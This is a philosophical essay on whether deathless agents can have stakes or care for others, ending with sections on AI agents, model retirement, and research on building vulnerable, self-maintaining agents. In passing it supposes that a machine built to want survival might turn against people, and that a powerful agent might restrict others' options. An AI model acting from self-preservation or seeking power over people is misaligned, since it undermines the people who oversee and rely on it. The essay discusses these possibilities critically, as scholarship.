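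Thomson reports that Haugeland's typical case is a scientific revolution. In the eighteenth century, for example, many chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. When the theory failed, a chemist who had built his career on it could no longer make sense of his instruments, results and skill as ways of studying phlogiston, because phlogiston didn't exist. On this model, facing death means committing oneself fully to a way of understanding things while staying ready to give it up if it stops working. Dreyfus and Rubin had already made a similar connection, saying that Heidegger thinks only an authentic scientist can break out of normal science.

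Haugeland's example of a chemist shows most clearly how the possibility of collapse could give someone a stake in what he does. The chemist cares whether an experiment comes out right partly because enough bad results would mean he could no longer be the chemist he is. He could care just as much if he were deathless. Haugeland thinks the link between the two senses of "death" is only metaphorical, and Thomson objects that this leaves Heidegger's use of the word unexplained.

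### Carman's reading, and death as pure possibility

In 2003, Carman first proposed that dying is the constant closing of possibilities. Whenever a person chooses one thing, she gives up others, some of them permanently. This closely resembles Ferrero's account of permanent opportunity costs, and it implies that the deathless Ines would be dying every time she permanently turned down a path. Dreyfus objected in the foreword that possibilities also constantly open up. He added that someone who marries wholeheartedly does not experience the other marriages she might have had as losses, because she has given up trivial possibilities for one worth living for.

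In his 2015 chapter, Carman concedes that his first proposal explained why death is constant but not why it is total. He now says that possibilities fall apart in the general sense in which "birds lay eggs" is true, although most birds, counting males and chicks, do not. People's projects tend to fall apart with time, fatigue and age, even if some never do. Carman thinks that lives are precious because they are as fragile as soap bubbles, and that without this fragility a life would be empty in much the way Williams feared.

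His comparison weakens this last claim. A generic sentence allows exceptions, and a penguin is no less a bird because it can't fly. If "lives fall apart" is true in the same way, a life that never fell apart would be unusual, and Carman needs some other reason for calling it empty. Besides, an endless life can include many projects that fall apart. An ageless body would remove one cause of this, but friends would still quarrel and institutes would still close.

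Carman also draws attention to the kind of possibility that death is, and some of Heidegger's remarks suggest that it is only a possibility. Finishing the catalogue is a possibility that Ines could make actual, but Heidegger says that death gives a person nothing to make actual and nothing that she could herself be. To face death is to live with the possibility kept open rather than to wait for an event, whether a last breath or a breakdown. On this reading, Blattner makes the same mistake as those who equate death with demise, because he too looks for something that happens.

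It is difficult to say whether a deathless agent could face a pure possibility. If the possibility never has to become actual, it is unclear why it should matter that Ines will never undergo demise. Someone who thinks it does matter could answer that she must be able to fail, even if failing is not a way she could ever be. That is reasonable, but Heidegger describes being unable to exist as anyone, and this remains possible for Ines as long as her roles can break down.

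### Thomson's bridge from demise to death

Thomson thinks that both camps have missed how demise and death are connected. Those who equate them cannot explain how people could live through death, and those who separate them completely cannot explain why Heidegger calls it "death". In his view, Heidegger starts from a familiar experience, in this case expecting one's demise, and looks for a deeper experience with the same structure.

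A small example of the deeper experience is that of a woman who goes to fill her cat's bowl just after the cat has died. She still has the habits of a pet owner, but no pet to look after. Thomson asks us to imagine all of a person's projects failing in this way at once. She would still recognise an espresso machine and know what it was for, but it would no longer be part of getting ready for work, because she could not go on being someone who works. She would still be striving to lead a life, but would have no project left to pursue. According to Thomson, she can learn from this that the striving is more basic to her than any of her roles. She can then take up a role again and give up the idea that there was only one right choice.

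Thomson also reverses the usual account of the fear of dying, arguing that the fear of demise is really a misplaced fear of world collapse. People imagine their own absence as though they would be there to suffer it, which is impossible, as Epicurus saw. But someone whose world has collapsed is still there to experience the loss. Thomson finds support in people's dread of dementia, and in reports he has heard after his talks that terminally ill people lose their fear when someone guides them in picturing their own end.

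He calls these reports very strong evidence, but they are second-hand, and the patients may have felt better because someone sat with them and talked openly. His account also leaves out Williams's reason for resisting death, which is that death frustrates what people want. A father with a young daughter may mind dying mainly because he will not see her grow up, and this has nothing to do with surviving the collapse of his world.

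Thomson links death to demise but insists that people can go through either without the other. Demise may explain why Heidegger chose the word "death", and it may be how mortals first come across the idea, but a deathless agent could reach the same experience in another way.

### Which agents could face death

| Agent | Demise | World collapse |
|---|---|---|
| A mortal person | Certain | Possible, though she may never go through it |
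| The deathless Ines | Impossible | Possible, perhaps many times |
| Someone deathless without knowing it | Impossible, but she expects it | Possible |
| A mortal animal with no view of who it is | It only perishes | Impossible |
| An invulnerable agent | Impossible | Impossible, if the collapse would harm it |

The deathless Ines can't face death if it means demise, but she can if it means world collapse. Suppose that Paul dies, a fungus wipes out the mosses, and the institute that was going to publish her catalogue closes. She still wakes at six to make Paul's tea. She can no longer be his friend in the way she was or the botanist she was, and she can't find anything else she is able to be. This can happen to her even if she will never die, and it could last indefinitely. Elina Makropulos, to whom singing and silence are the same, may already be in this condition.

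A mortal animal, on the other hand, might not be able to face death at all. Its life will end, but if it has no view of who it is, it has no such view to lose. The distinction is not sharp, because a dog that waits at the gate for a dead owner behaves rather like the woman with the cat's bowl, and we would have to know more about dogs to say how similar the two cases are. But if the world-collapse reading is right, being mortal is neither sufficient nor necessary for facing death.

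The third premise would then have to change, so that having something at stake requires that an agent's way of being someone can fail, rather than that its life can end. This would exclude an invulnerable god, and perhaps an agent that never had roles or commitments, but it would not exclude agents merely because they were deathless.

### Whether it matters that new starts run out

A defender of mortality can accept that death is world collapse and still hold that collapse is serious only because people die. The tennis player who loses her sport at thirty has time for perhaps two or three other lives, and she cannot get back the years she gave to tennis. A deathless player could keep starting new lives, as a surgeon, then a sailor, then something nobody has yet thought of, so the collapse of one world would be no worse than a long delay. Dreyfus and Rubin's remark that there will always be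 something else seems to fit her better than it fits any mortal.

This is partly right. Losing one's life's work is usually worse at seventy than at twenty-five, because less time remains for anything else. The deathless player avoids that problem. But the number of new starts left does not explain most of what is bad about such a loss. A dancer who ruins her knee at nineteen may have sixty years ahead of her and still be devastated, because she wanted to dance and training as a lawyer will not give her that. Likewise, Ines can make new friends for ever, but they will not replace Paul.

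Unlimited time does not guarantee unlimited new starts either. To use one, a person has to be able to care about something again, and a collapse puts that ability in doubt. Thomson notes that nobody can be sure of finding a way back. Suppose that one collapse in ten leaves a person permanently unable to take up anything new. A mortal who goes through two in her lifetime has an 81% chance of recovering from both. Unless her chance of recovering rises fast enough, a deathless woman who keeps going through collapses is as certain to suffer a permanent one eventually as Ines was to betray a friend, and she would have to live with it for ever.

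A person can run out of new starts for reasons other than demise. If people take their roles from their culture, as Heidegger thinks, a culture that offers fewer roles leaves everyone fewer ways to begin again. Williams would add that a person's character limits how many roles she could care about.

Dreyfus and Rubin's athlete also poses a problem for the middle position, because he is mortal and has few new starts, yet he gives up his sport without grief. The tennis player with the same number of years left is devastated. They differ in how committed they were to the sport, and a deathless player could be as committed as either of them.

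## Whether caring about others depends on one's own death

A tennis player who loses her sport loses something of her own, but ethical judgment is largely about what happens to other people. Even if Ines's choices matter to her because her life will end, it does not follow that she can care about Paul only if her life will end. To draw that conclusion, a defender of mortality has to add that people's concern for others comes from concern for their own limited lives. For example, Ines might care about Paul only because he is part of the life she is trying to use well before it ends.

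One way to test whether caring about others depends on one's own death is to keep people's lifespans the same and change what happens to everyone else after they die. Scheffler does this with two thought experiments in *The Afterlife*. By "the afterlife" he means the survival of other people after one's own death.

### Two ways for humanity to end

In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, you will live to a normal age, but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Part of the horror is that everyone you love who is still alive will die suddenly, but Scheffler also expects many projects to lose their point. A cancer researcher who knew about the asteroid might well give up, because a cure may be decades away and most of its value lies in helping great numbers of people over a long time. Yet researchers work on cancer cheerfully although they may die before anyone finds a cure,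 so their own deaths do not spoil the project for them as everyone else's would.

The infertility scenario comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, but humanity will end with the last generation. James's characters become apathetic and lose interest even in sex. Scheffler finds this broadly plausible. His afterlife conjecture is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them.

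He concludes that in one respect the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. He mainly means that we depend on these strangers, because much of what we do would seem pointless without them. He does not mean that we are secretly very altruistic.

The conjecture is about how people would react, and some of the evidence for it comes from a novel. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, points out that James's characters hoard goods because there will be no younger people to look after them in old age, so selfishness explains part of the collapse. Scheffler anticipated a similar worry. He imagines robots that would take good care of the last generation, and thinks people would still find the prospect catastrophic. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt was more sceptical. He said that producing a marvellous painting could satisfy an artist even if nobody would be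 alive to admire it after the thirty days. Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, replies by imagining Frankfurt alone on an island that will sink soon after his death, and doubts that Frankfurt would bother to write philosophy there.

Scheffler allows some exceptions. People in an infertile world would still want relief from severe pain, and their friendships would probably still matter to them. Ines might abandon her catalogue, since there would soon be no botanists to use it, but she would presumably still want to sit with Paul. Her care for him does not seem to depend on humanity having a future, and the catalogue's importance to her seems to depend more on humanity's future than on her own.

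### What the scenarios can show about a deathless person

If people cared about others only as part of their own limited lives, the asteroid would hardly trouble them, because it arrives after those lives are over. The scenarios therefore count against the simplest version of the added claim. But Scheffler varies only what happens after people die. Everyone in his scenarios is mortal, so they can't show whether people who never died would care about others.

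Altshuler thinks the comparison between our own survival and humanity's is unfair. Mortals can finish very little in one lifetime, so they take up projects that others can continue. It is no surprise that their deaths do not spoil projects they chose knowing they would die. A fair comparison would involve immortals who discovered that they were mortal. An immortal who had set out to record the extinction of every star as it happened would find the news devastating.

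He also suggests that concern for the afterlife is really concern for one's own survival. People want to leave traces of themselves, such as children, books and memories, and somebody has to be there to notice them. If this explained all our concern for future people, a deathless person would not need that concern, and caring about strangers would depend on one's own death after all.

The desire to leave a trace explains some people's concerns better than others', and Altshuler does not claim that it explains everything. It fits a novelist who hopes for readers in the next century. But a cancer researcher who heard that a rival was about to find the cure might be disappointed for herself and relieved for the patients, and her relief would have nothing to do with leaving a trace. Altshuler himself says that people in an infertile world might have reason to protect other species, although the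 animals would not remember them. He treats this as the next best thing to a human afterlife, but a simpler explanation is that people care what happens to the animals.

Hiller raises a different difficulty with the example of a traveller crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. If the apples go bad, she can survive on the oranges. If the oranges then go bad too, she will die. This does not show that oranges are worth more than apples, because the apples would have seemed worth more if the oranges had gone bad first. Mortals are like the traveller after she has lost the apples. They cannot live for ever, so they may mind terribly about losing future generations because nothing else is left to continue. A deathless person still has her own future and might mind less.

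Ines might also mind more than mortals in the infertile world do, because they only foresee an empty earth, while she, being deathless, would have to live there. Scheffler says he would rather die than go on as the only human being, because almost nothing would matter in a world without other people. Ines could not make that choice. He also discusses a scene in the film *Annie Hall* in which a boy refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Audiences laugh because that day is billions of years away, but Ines will still be alive then.

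Scheffler's remarks about religious believers suggest that expecting to live for ever need not stop anyone from caring. He grants that people can keep leading lives full of things they value if they believe either that they will survive death or that humanity will outlast them. He worries that the first belief may reconcile people too easily to the end of life on earth. His concession is hard to square with *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, where he holds that personal immortality would undermine our confidence in our values. He could answer that believers still expect their lives on earth to end. Altshuler similarly says that even the most devout do not assume they have unlimited time to finish what they have begun here. So believers show that people can care about others while expecting to exist for ever, but not that they could care without any deadline.

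In *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, Cholbi (2015) questions what Scheffler's scenarios reveal about how people value things. Scheffler takes our reactions to show that we care about more than experiences, that we do more than add up good and bad consequences, that we want to preserve what we value, and that we want a personal connection to the future. Cholbi argues that someone with none of these attitudes would have equally strong reasons to want humanity to continue. If she thought only experiences mattered, she could still be distressed for the last generation, who would grieve and watch their projects fail. If she cared only about consequences, she could want humanity to continue for as long as future lives were worth living.

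Cholbi also considers people whom the philosopher Galen Strawson calls Episodics. They know they have a past and a future, but they have little sense that their present self existed years ago or will exist years from now, and they tend not to see their lives as stories. An Episodic would not want later generations to complete her story, but she could still hope that humanity survives because that would make the world better. Cholbi finds it "strangely egoistic" by comparison to want humanity to survive so that it can complete one's own story.

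If Cholbi is right, Scheffler's scenarios are weaker evidence about human values than they seem, but a deathless person has less to worry about. The Episodic's reason for wanting others to flourish does not depend on the length or shape of her own life, so an immortal could have the same reason. But Cholbi's argument concerns what people have reason to hope for, and someone can have a reason without being moved by it. It is easier to judge whether other people's troubles could also move a deathless person by considering a case in which she has to deal with them.

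### A deathless physician

Suppose Paul's doctor, Brandt, became deathless at forty and has practised for four centuries since. She can still feel pain and grief. All her patients are mortal, and about twenty die each year, so she has lost some eight thousand. She has known few of them for more than fifty years. If she misses a tumour, she cannot correct the mistake in a later century.

On one influential view, this is all that responsibility needs. *Death and the Other* contrasts Heidegger, who thought responsibility begins with concern for one's own being, with the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought it begins when one meets another person who can die. Brandt meets such a person every time Paul comes in. Borţun (2016), in *Substitution and mit(da)sein*, argues that the two views are compatible, because a Heideggerian can understand responsibility for others as care for what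 they themselves care about. Brandt would show this kind of care if, before planning Paul's treatment, she asked him what he wanted to do with his ten years.

She does lack some things that a mortal doctor has, most obviously the fear of dying, and this could affect her judgment. If Paul doesn't want to hear his chances, a doctor who had never been afraid of death might think him foolish and tell him anyway. Brandt was mortal once and remembers the fear. A doctor who had always been deathless would have to learn about it from patients, as male obstetricians learn about labour from women. That is a handicap, but fear can mislead a doctor too. *Death and the Other* argues that confronting death is traumatic and makes people flee. A doctor who dreads her own death may put off telling a patient that he is dying, or order one more course of chemotherapy to avoid the conversation.

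Brandt can be moved by Paul's fear without sharing it. A father who knows there is nothing under the bed still gets up when his daughter screams, because she is frightened. Paul might still find it easier to talk to someone who will also die. People with a serious illness often seek out others who have it, and Brandt cannot offer him that.

Because her time is unlimited, she may also misjudge delays. A six-month wait for a scan is nothing to her, but it is a twentieth of Paul's remaining time and half of what is left to a patient with a year to live. She can work out these fractions, but nothing in her own life reminds her to. This may be her most dangerous weakness as a doctor, since she could be kind to every patient she saw and still let the waiting list grow.

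A mortal doctor who sits up all night with Paul gives up part of her limited life. Brandt, who is deathless like Ines, does not, but she need not be any less willing to stay, because a good doctor stays for the patient's sake. The sacrifice matters more as evidence for Paul, who cannot see into either doctor's mind and can take it as some sign that the mortal doctor cares about him. With Brandt, he has to rely on other evidence, such as her four hundred years of turning up when patients needed her.

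The last difference is exposure to risk. In an epidemic, doctors who stay at work may die, while Brandt risks only being ill. She may do more good than they can, because the disease will never kill her. But if she recommends a new vaccine with a small chance of a fatal reaction, taking it herself will not reassure anyone.

Passengers trust a pilot partly because the pilot would die in a crash too. But they also rely on air traffic controllers, who are safe on the ground. Controllers must pass examinations and answer to an inquiry after an accident, and most would be horrified to cause one. Brandt is in a controller's position. If she killed Paul by mistake, she could lose her licence, and she would have to live for ever with what she had done. She therefore meets the requirement in *The Metaphysics We Train* that whoever decides must be able to suffer for being wrong.

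A doctor who shares her patients' risk may check more carefully, but sharing it does not help her know what is right. Shared risk matters most when people have no other way to tell whether someone is competent or means well. If a deathless queen could start a war in which only her mortal subjects would die, they would be sensible to want a veto, however kind she seemed.

A more serious threat to Brandt's concern for others is that she has seen so many people die. Scheffler says that people who value things give "hostages to fortune", meaning that they can be hurt by what happens to those things, and Brandt has cared about thousands of people. She might protect herself by caring less, and end up as cold as Elina Makropulos. But the cause would be the number of deaths she had witnessed rather than her own deathlessness, since a mortal surgeon in a war can go numb within months. Brandt would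 also have more time to rest than the surgeon.

### If nobody could die

Brandt's case leaves open the possibility that a deathless person can care about others only because those others are mortal. Levinas's view seems to imply this, since in a world without death nobody could meet a mortal person. *Death and the Other* rejects that starting point and holds that responsibility has to rest on life, including people's capacity to be affected by things, rather than on death.

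Suppose that Paul and everyone else become deathless too, but can still be hurt. Murder, manslaughter, execution and leaving someone to die would be impossible. Nobody could neglect a dying friend, ignore a will or break a deathbed promise. A robber could no longer threaten to kill, although he could threaten something worse. Doctors would never have to decide whether to help a patient die, because they could not do it even if the patient begged.

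Other wrongs remain, and deathlessness changes some of them. People who betray a friend now may not get to apologise before the friend dies. Among the deathless it would never be too late to apologise, but the friend might also resent the betrayal for ever. A boy whose classmates humiliate him can expect that everyone who saw it will eventually die, whereas deathless classmates could bring it up until they forgot.

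Domination would probably become worse under a deathless dictator, because his subjects could not rely on his death to end his rule. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until he died in 1975, and the country held free elections less than two years later.

It is harder to say how much deathless people would mind any of this. Altshuler thinks we have no idea what immortals' projects would be like, and someone with a plan for the next ten million years might see a century in prison as a brief interruption. But a beating from the guards would hurt her as much as it would hurt a mortal prisoner.

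Hiller asks readers to consider several combinations, including one in which people stop dying and also stop having children. He suspects that many people would prefer this to the present arrangement, in which everyone dies and new people take their place. If he is right, people may dread the infertility scenario mainly because it would leave the world empty, which would not happen in a deathless community. Many of the projects that Scheffler expects to collapse would still make sense there. A cure for cancer would matter even more than it does now, since without one a patient might be in pain forever.

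Deathless agents could still enslave one another, which would be a serious wrong. A slave wants to be free, and her owner has a reason to free her whether or not she can die. This counts against the claim that morality without death is closer to etiquette than to ethics, which might appeal to someone who thinks, as Nussbaum once did, that the virtues get their seriousness from death. Much of ordinary moral life also has nothing to do with killing. Ines has never been tempted to murder anyone, and her hardest moral question is whether to leave Paul lonely for ten years.

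People would have much less reason to care about others if everyone were invulnerable as well as deathless. Nobody could cause pain or do damage, and helping anyone would be pointless. There might still be wrongs that do no harm. For example, if Ines secretly read her neighbour's diary, he would be no worse off, but he might have a right to complain.

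## Artificial agents: what can end for them, and agents built to be mortal

No existing software is deathless in the way that Ines is, though people sometimes treat AI systems as real examples of deathless agents. A program doesn't age, and anyone who has its files can copy them, but people can also delete those files, and hardware fails. In *Synthesizing Methuselah*, Gibson (2023) thinks that even future machines with minds as morally important as ours could at most be ageless, because anything that obeys the second law of thermodynamics can be destroyed.

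### What can end for a software agent

A language model consists mainly of its weights, an enormous set of numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. The same weights can run thousands of conversations at once, so what can end for the agent depends on what we count as the agent.

When a conversation with a language model ends, one run of the model stops, but the weights don't change. The conversation is permanently lost if nobody has saved the text, but with the text the model can resume it a year later, and two copies could even continue it in different directions.

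When a company retires a model, it stops offering the model to users but may keep the weights. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised that for at least as long as the company existed, it would keep the weights of every model it had released to the public. A model retired on those terms no longer runs, but someone could start it again.

Deleting a model's weights is final only if no copy survives. Suppose a company keeps three copies in different places, each with a 1% chance of being lost in any year, and replaces lost copies every January. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three in one year is one in a million. But extra copies don't protect against something that removes them all at once, such as a decision by the company or its collapse. If the chance of that is one in a thousand a year, the yearly risk of losing the model stays at about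 one in a thousand however many more copies the company keeps. Once a developer has published the weights for anyone to download, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy.

A robot can also lose its body. Suppose a robot in Paul's nursing home helps him wash and dress, and the staff back up its memory every night. One morning it promises to play cards with him after supper, but at noon it falls down the stairs and breaks. The staff load last night's backup into a new body. Almost all of the robot has survived, but the backup has no record of the promise, so Paul is left waiting for his game.

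| What ends | What is lost | What copies can save |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation | One run of the model and the text it was working from | Everything, if somebody kept the text |
| A model's service | Its work and its contact with users | The weights, which someone could run again |
| Every copy of the weights | The model itself | Nothing, though extra copies make this less likely |
| A robot's body | Its sensors and limbs, and whatever it learned since the last backup | Everything up to the last backup |

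A model is therefore roughly ageless, while a single conversation may last ten minutes. Neither fact is enough to determine whether anything matters to the system, and copying the system does not make its choices reversible. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a suicidal man and he dies, restoring the chatbot from a backup will not undo his death.

### Whether AI cannot care because it has no death

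*The Metaphysics We Train* bases its claim that AI has nothing at stake partly on how reinforcement learning works. A program learning a game plays it many thousands of times, and the game restarts whenever the program dies. The paper concludes that such a program has "infinite lives" and so calculates without finitude.

This is true of the training but not of what the program calculates. The program adds up rewards only until the current game ends, so it calculates the value of each move exactly as it would if no other game followed. The paper adds that designers don't include the discount factor to model mortality, but it works like a risk of dying regardless. This doesn't show that the program cares about anything, but it does show that if the program doesn't care, having infinite lives isn't the reason.

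*The Metaphysics We Train* moves between several senses of death, from Heidegger's to the end of an episode in training and finally to bodily vulnerability. In discussing the last, it turns to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has compared emotion to a value function, a program's estimate of how good its situation is. Sutskever mentions patients with damage to the front of the brain who deliberate endlessly because nothing matters to them. The paper takes this to show what machines lack. But these patients are as mortal as anyone else, so their condition suggests that caring depends on emotion and that mortality alone is not enough to produce it.

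The paper also gives examples of failures it attributes to the lack of care. A triage program designed to cut costs succeeds by denying treatment to expensive patients, and it cannot question whether costs should be cut. The paper admits that companies and bureaucracies full of mortals behave in the same way, but says that a human manager, such as one who uses an algorithm to schedule her workers, can at least feel that something is wrong. Her unease is presumably about the workers, and a deathless manager could feel it too. The paper interprets such failures without disputing the technical explanations for them, so it gives little reason to expect that a mortal machine would avoid them.

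*Death-Awareness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks whether AI could replace doctors. It argues that seriously ill patients often have to work out again who they are, and that a doctor who has faced death can help them do it. The essay uses "death" in Heidegger's sense, to mean a collapse of meaning that can happen repeatedly during a life. On this view, newborn babies cannot experience death, though they can die in the ordinary sense.

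About machines, however, the essay says that death "is not defined for AI", and infers that AI can have no moods and no sense of itself. This seems to switch to the ordinary sense of death. If death is a collapse of meaning, a machine whose understanding of itself could collapse might die without being destroyed. The essay would need a separate argument that machines lack such an understanding. It suggests giving AI a body that can be hurt, and accepts that a machine that wanted to survive might turn against people.

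Yacobi (2025) argues in *The Ontological Barrier of Artificial Intelligence* that knowing that life is temporary shapes human creativity and morality, and that AI cannot have this knowledge because it cannot understand its own existence. If so, the obstacle for AI is a lack of self-awareness rather than deathlessness. A robot certain to rust away in ten years would face the same obstacle, while someone who was deathless without knowing it would not. Yacobi also says that AI doesn't feel exhaustion or illness. That may well be important, but it doesn't depend on mortality, since the deathless Ines feels both.

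A Heideggerian can deny that AI systems are like us without mentioning death. In *Do AIs Have Dasein?*, Resto Quiñones starts from Heidegger's claim that people always exist with others, and draws on René Girard to argue that being with others requires imitating them. In the Gospel of Luke, Peter sits down among strangers round a fire, and on Girard's reading he copies them in order to belong, to the point of denying that he knows Jesus. Imitating in this sense requires finding things meaningful and taking a practical stance towards them, which Resto Quiñones thinks machines cannot do.

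The argument depends heavily on that last claim, which Resto Quiñones supports by comparing a machine to a rock, which nobody could surprise. A program that predicts what will happen next can at least detect a failed prediction, though that may be less than surprise. But if the argument succeeds, making machines mortal would not help.

### Agents built to be mortal

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, think that present AI systems lack something that living things get from being vulnerable and mortal. They propose to build agents that have it, and expect these agents to cope better with unfamiliar situations and to care about others. The ten authors include the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and B. Scot Rousse, who wrote with Dreyfus about how people acquire skills.

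They define a terminal state as one from which the agent can reach no other state. Losing a computer game doesn't count, because something outside the program restarts the game. An agent's integrity is its ability to avoid terminal states, given the present condition of its sensors, its moving parts and its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions). Its vulnerability is the extent to which changes in these things make a terminal state more likely. For example, a scratch on its camera makes Paul's robot more likely to fall down the stairs.

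Empowerment is how much the agent's actions influence what happens within some period. Christov-Moore and colleagues also include how accurately the agent can predict the results. In the standard mathematical version, empowerment is the most information an outcome can carry about which action the agent chose, across all the ways the agent could choose among its actions. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment equals log₂ N, where N is the number of distinguishable outcomes.

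Suppose the robot is in the hallway and can go to Paul's room, the kitchen, the laundry or its charger. It has four distinguishable outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the kitchen and laundry doors jam, trying either leaves it in the hallway. It then has three outcomes, and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If its processor burns out, only one outcome is possible whatever command anyone sends, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

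Empowerment requires influence over which outcome occurs, so having many possible outcomes is not enough. If a steering fault took the robot to one of the four rooms at random, whatever it tried to do, its empowerment would also be zero. Empowerment depends on the period considered, too. A robot stuck in a lift for an hour cannot influence where it will be in the next minute, but it may have plenty of influence over where it will be tomorrow, so it is not in a terminal state.

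By these definitions, a deathless agent could count as mortal. If someone sealed Ines in rock forever, she would go on existing, but nothing she did would affect the world around her. That is very close to a terminal state, and Tithonus is not far from it. Christov-Moore and colleagues say they use Heidegger's term as a mnemonic for a formal property, not as a metaphysical claim. An agent has this property if it can permanently lose its power to affect what happens, which requires neither a limited lifespan nor the end of a life.

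The framework also covers smaller losses. Unscrewing the lid of a glass jar is easy to undo, for example, but smashing the jar is very hard to undo. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that some choices trap an agent in a part of its world that it could not leave even in infinite time. Like Ferrero's scarce opportunities, these traps affect deathless agents as much as mortal ones.

### From looking after oneself to looking after others

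Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument that such agents would come to care about others has roughly five steps:

1. An agent that tends to drift towards terminal states has to keep working to maintain itself.
2. Over a long period, the best way to do this is to keep many options open, and so to increase its empowerment.
3. To keep its options open, it has to understand how other agents affect what it can do.
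4. Agents that cooperate can usually do more than agents that work alone or fight, so it has a reason to protect the others' ability to act.
5. It doesn't fully control its own parts, and some other agents are reliable and easy to predict, so it may come to treat those agents as part of itself.

Simulations support the idea that agents can learn to maintain themselves without an explicit reward for surviving. Christov-Moore and colleagues mostly offer arguments for the remaining steps. In the experiments they cite on helping, researchers give an agent a concern for its partner, or for variety in what its partner does, so the results don't show that such a concern grows out of self-maintenance.

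The appeal to cooperation gives the robot a good reason to look after the technician who repairs it, but much less reason to look after Paul, who cannot repair anything and has about ten years to live. Christov-Moore and colleagues admit that agents may try to gain options by restricting others, but think this usually backfires where everyone depends on everyone else. But an agent much more powerful than the people around it might not depend on them.

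An agent that treats others as part of itself could care for them in a less calculating way. But on this account, others become part of the agent's self by being reliable and well coordinated with it. A frightened patient who keeps changing his mind about supper is neither reliable nor well coordinated with the agent, yet he may need care most.

### An experiment on sharing food

The most relevant experiment they cite is in Yoshida and Man's *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). The primatologist Frans de Waal had found that a capuchin monkey with food will share it with another monkey through a mesh. Yoshida and Man simulated a simple version of this with two agents. The Possessor has food, while the Partner has none and cannot act.

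Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low, and it then stays low until the agent gets food. The Possessor can either eat, which makes its own energy high, or pass food, which makes the Partner's energy high. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row, the run ends for both.

Yoshida and Man gave the Possessor a drive, a measure of how far it is from its preferred condition, and rewarded it for reducing this drive. They compared four versions. In one, the Possessor's drive depended only on its own energy. In another, it could also observe the Partner's energy, which Yoshida and Man call cognitive empathy. In a third, it could not observe the Partner, but half of the Partner's drive was added to its own, which they call affective empathy. The last version had both kinds of empathy. They trained each version 20 times,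 with runs of up to 2,000 steps.

Possessors that could only observe the Partner's need rarely passed food, and the runs stayed short. Possessors whose drive included the Partner's kept both agents going for long periods. Among these, the ones that could not see the Partner's energy passed food often and indiscriminately, while the ones that could see it were better at passing food when the Partner's energy was low.

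With Yoshida and Man's numbers, the drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, a difference of 2.94. If a well-fed Possessor passes food instead of eating, it runs a 10% risk of becoming hungry, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. If its drive depends only on its own energy, it gets nothing in return, whether or not it can see that the Partner is hungry. If its drive includes half of the Partner's, feeding a hungry Partner lowers that drive by half of 2.94, or about 1.47, so passing the food is clearly the better choice.

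This calculation does not depend on the fact that the run can end. A Possessor that could never die would have the same reason to share if the Partner's drive were part of its own. The agents could die in all four of Yoshida and Man's conditions, so there was no deathless version for comparison. Their results show that being able to die and to observe another's need is not enough to make an agent help.

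They do not show what an agent that badly wanted to survive would have done. The Possessor's reward at each step is the fall in its drive, so its total reward for a run, ignoring discounting, is its starting drive minus its final drive. So a well-fed Possessor whose run ends early because the Partner has starved earns no less than one that stays well fed for 2,000 steps. If Yoshida and Man had rewarded the Possessor for every step it survived, it would have had a selfish reason to feed the Partner, because the Partner's death would end its own run. That would be the kind of useful cooperation that Christov-Moore and colleagues describe, but not concern for the Partner.

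In two more complicated simulations, again only agents whose drives were linked learned to help. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and accidents occasionally left one of them unable to move until the other brought it food.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, a longer version of the work, Yoshida and Man (2025) stopped giving the Possessor direct access to the Partner's energy. The Possessor saw only an "expression", five numbers that a fixed network produced from the Partner's energy. Its own energy produced expressions in the same way, so it could learn to decode them by studying itself. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived in the row of five positions, with 95% confidence intervals.

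| The Possessor's access to the Partner | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees expressions only | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Sees decoded energy only | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Partner's decoded drive added to its own | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Added drive, and sees expressions | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Added drive, and sees decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

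A Partner that started at its ideal energy and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the Possessors that only observed did little better than if they had never shared. Training the decoder helped, but linking the drives kept the Partner alive much longer even with an untrained one. Yoshida and Man had not expected this and say it needs more study.

### The agent and its pet

Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024), which replaces reward with a drive towards variety. At each step the agent gains αH(A) + βH(S′), where H(A) measures how varied its actions are and H(S′) measures how unpredictable the next state of the world is. The weights α and β set how much each counts, and the agent maximizes the discounted total. A dead agent can only stay where it is, so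 it gains nothing. The agent therefore avoids death even though it is not rewarded for being alive.

In one simulation, an agent with a limited supply of energy wandered through four rooms, but headed straight for food when its energy ran low. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extended the approach to agents that are unsure what state they are in. These agents also switched between looking for food and exploring, depending on their energy and beliefs.

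In the simulation most relevant to care, an agent shares a space with a pet that moves at random. The agent can press a lever to open or close a fence, which confines the pet but not the agent. When β was 0, so that only the variety of its own actions counted, the agent left the fence open about half the time. When β was 1, it left the fence open nearly all the time. This gave the pet more room to move, but the agent gave up some variety in its own actions because it used the lever less. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism.

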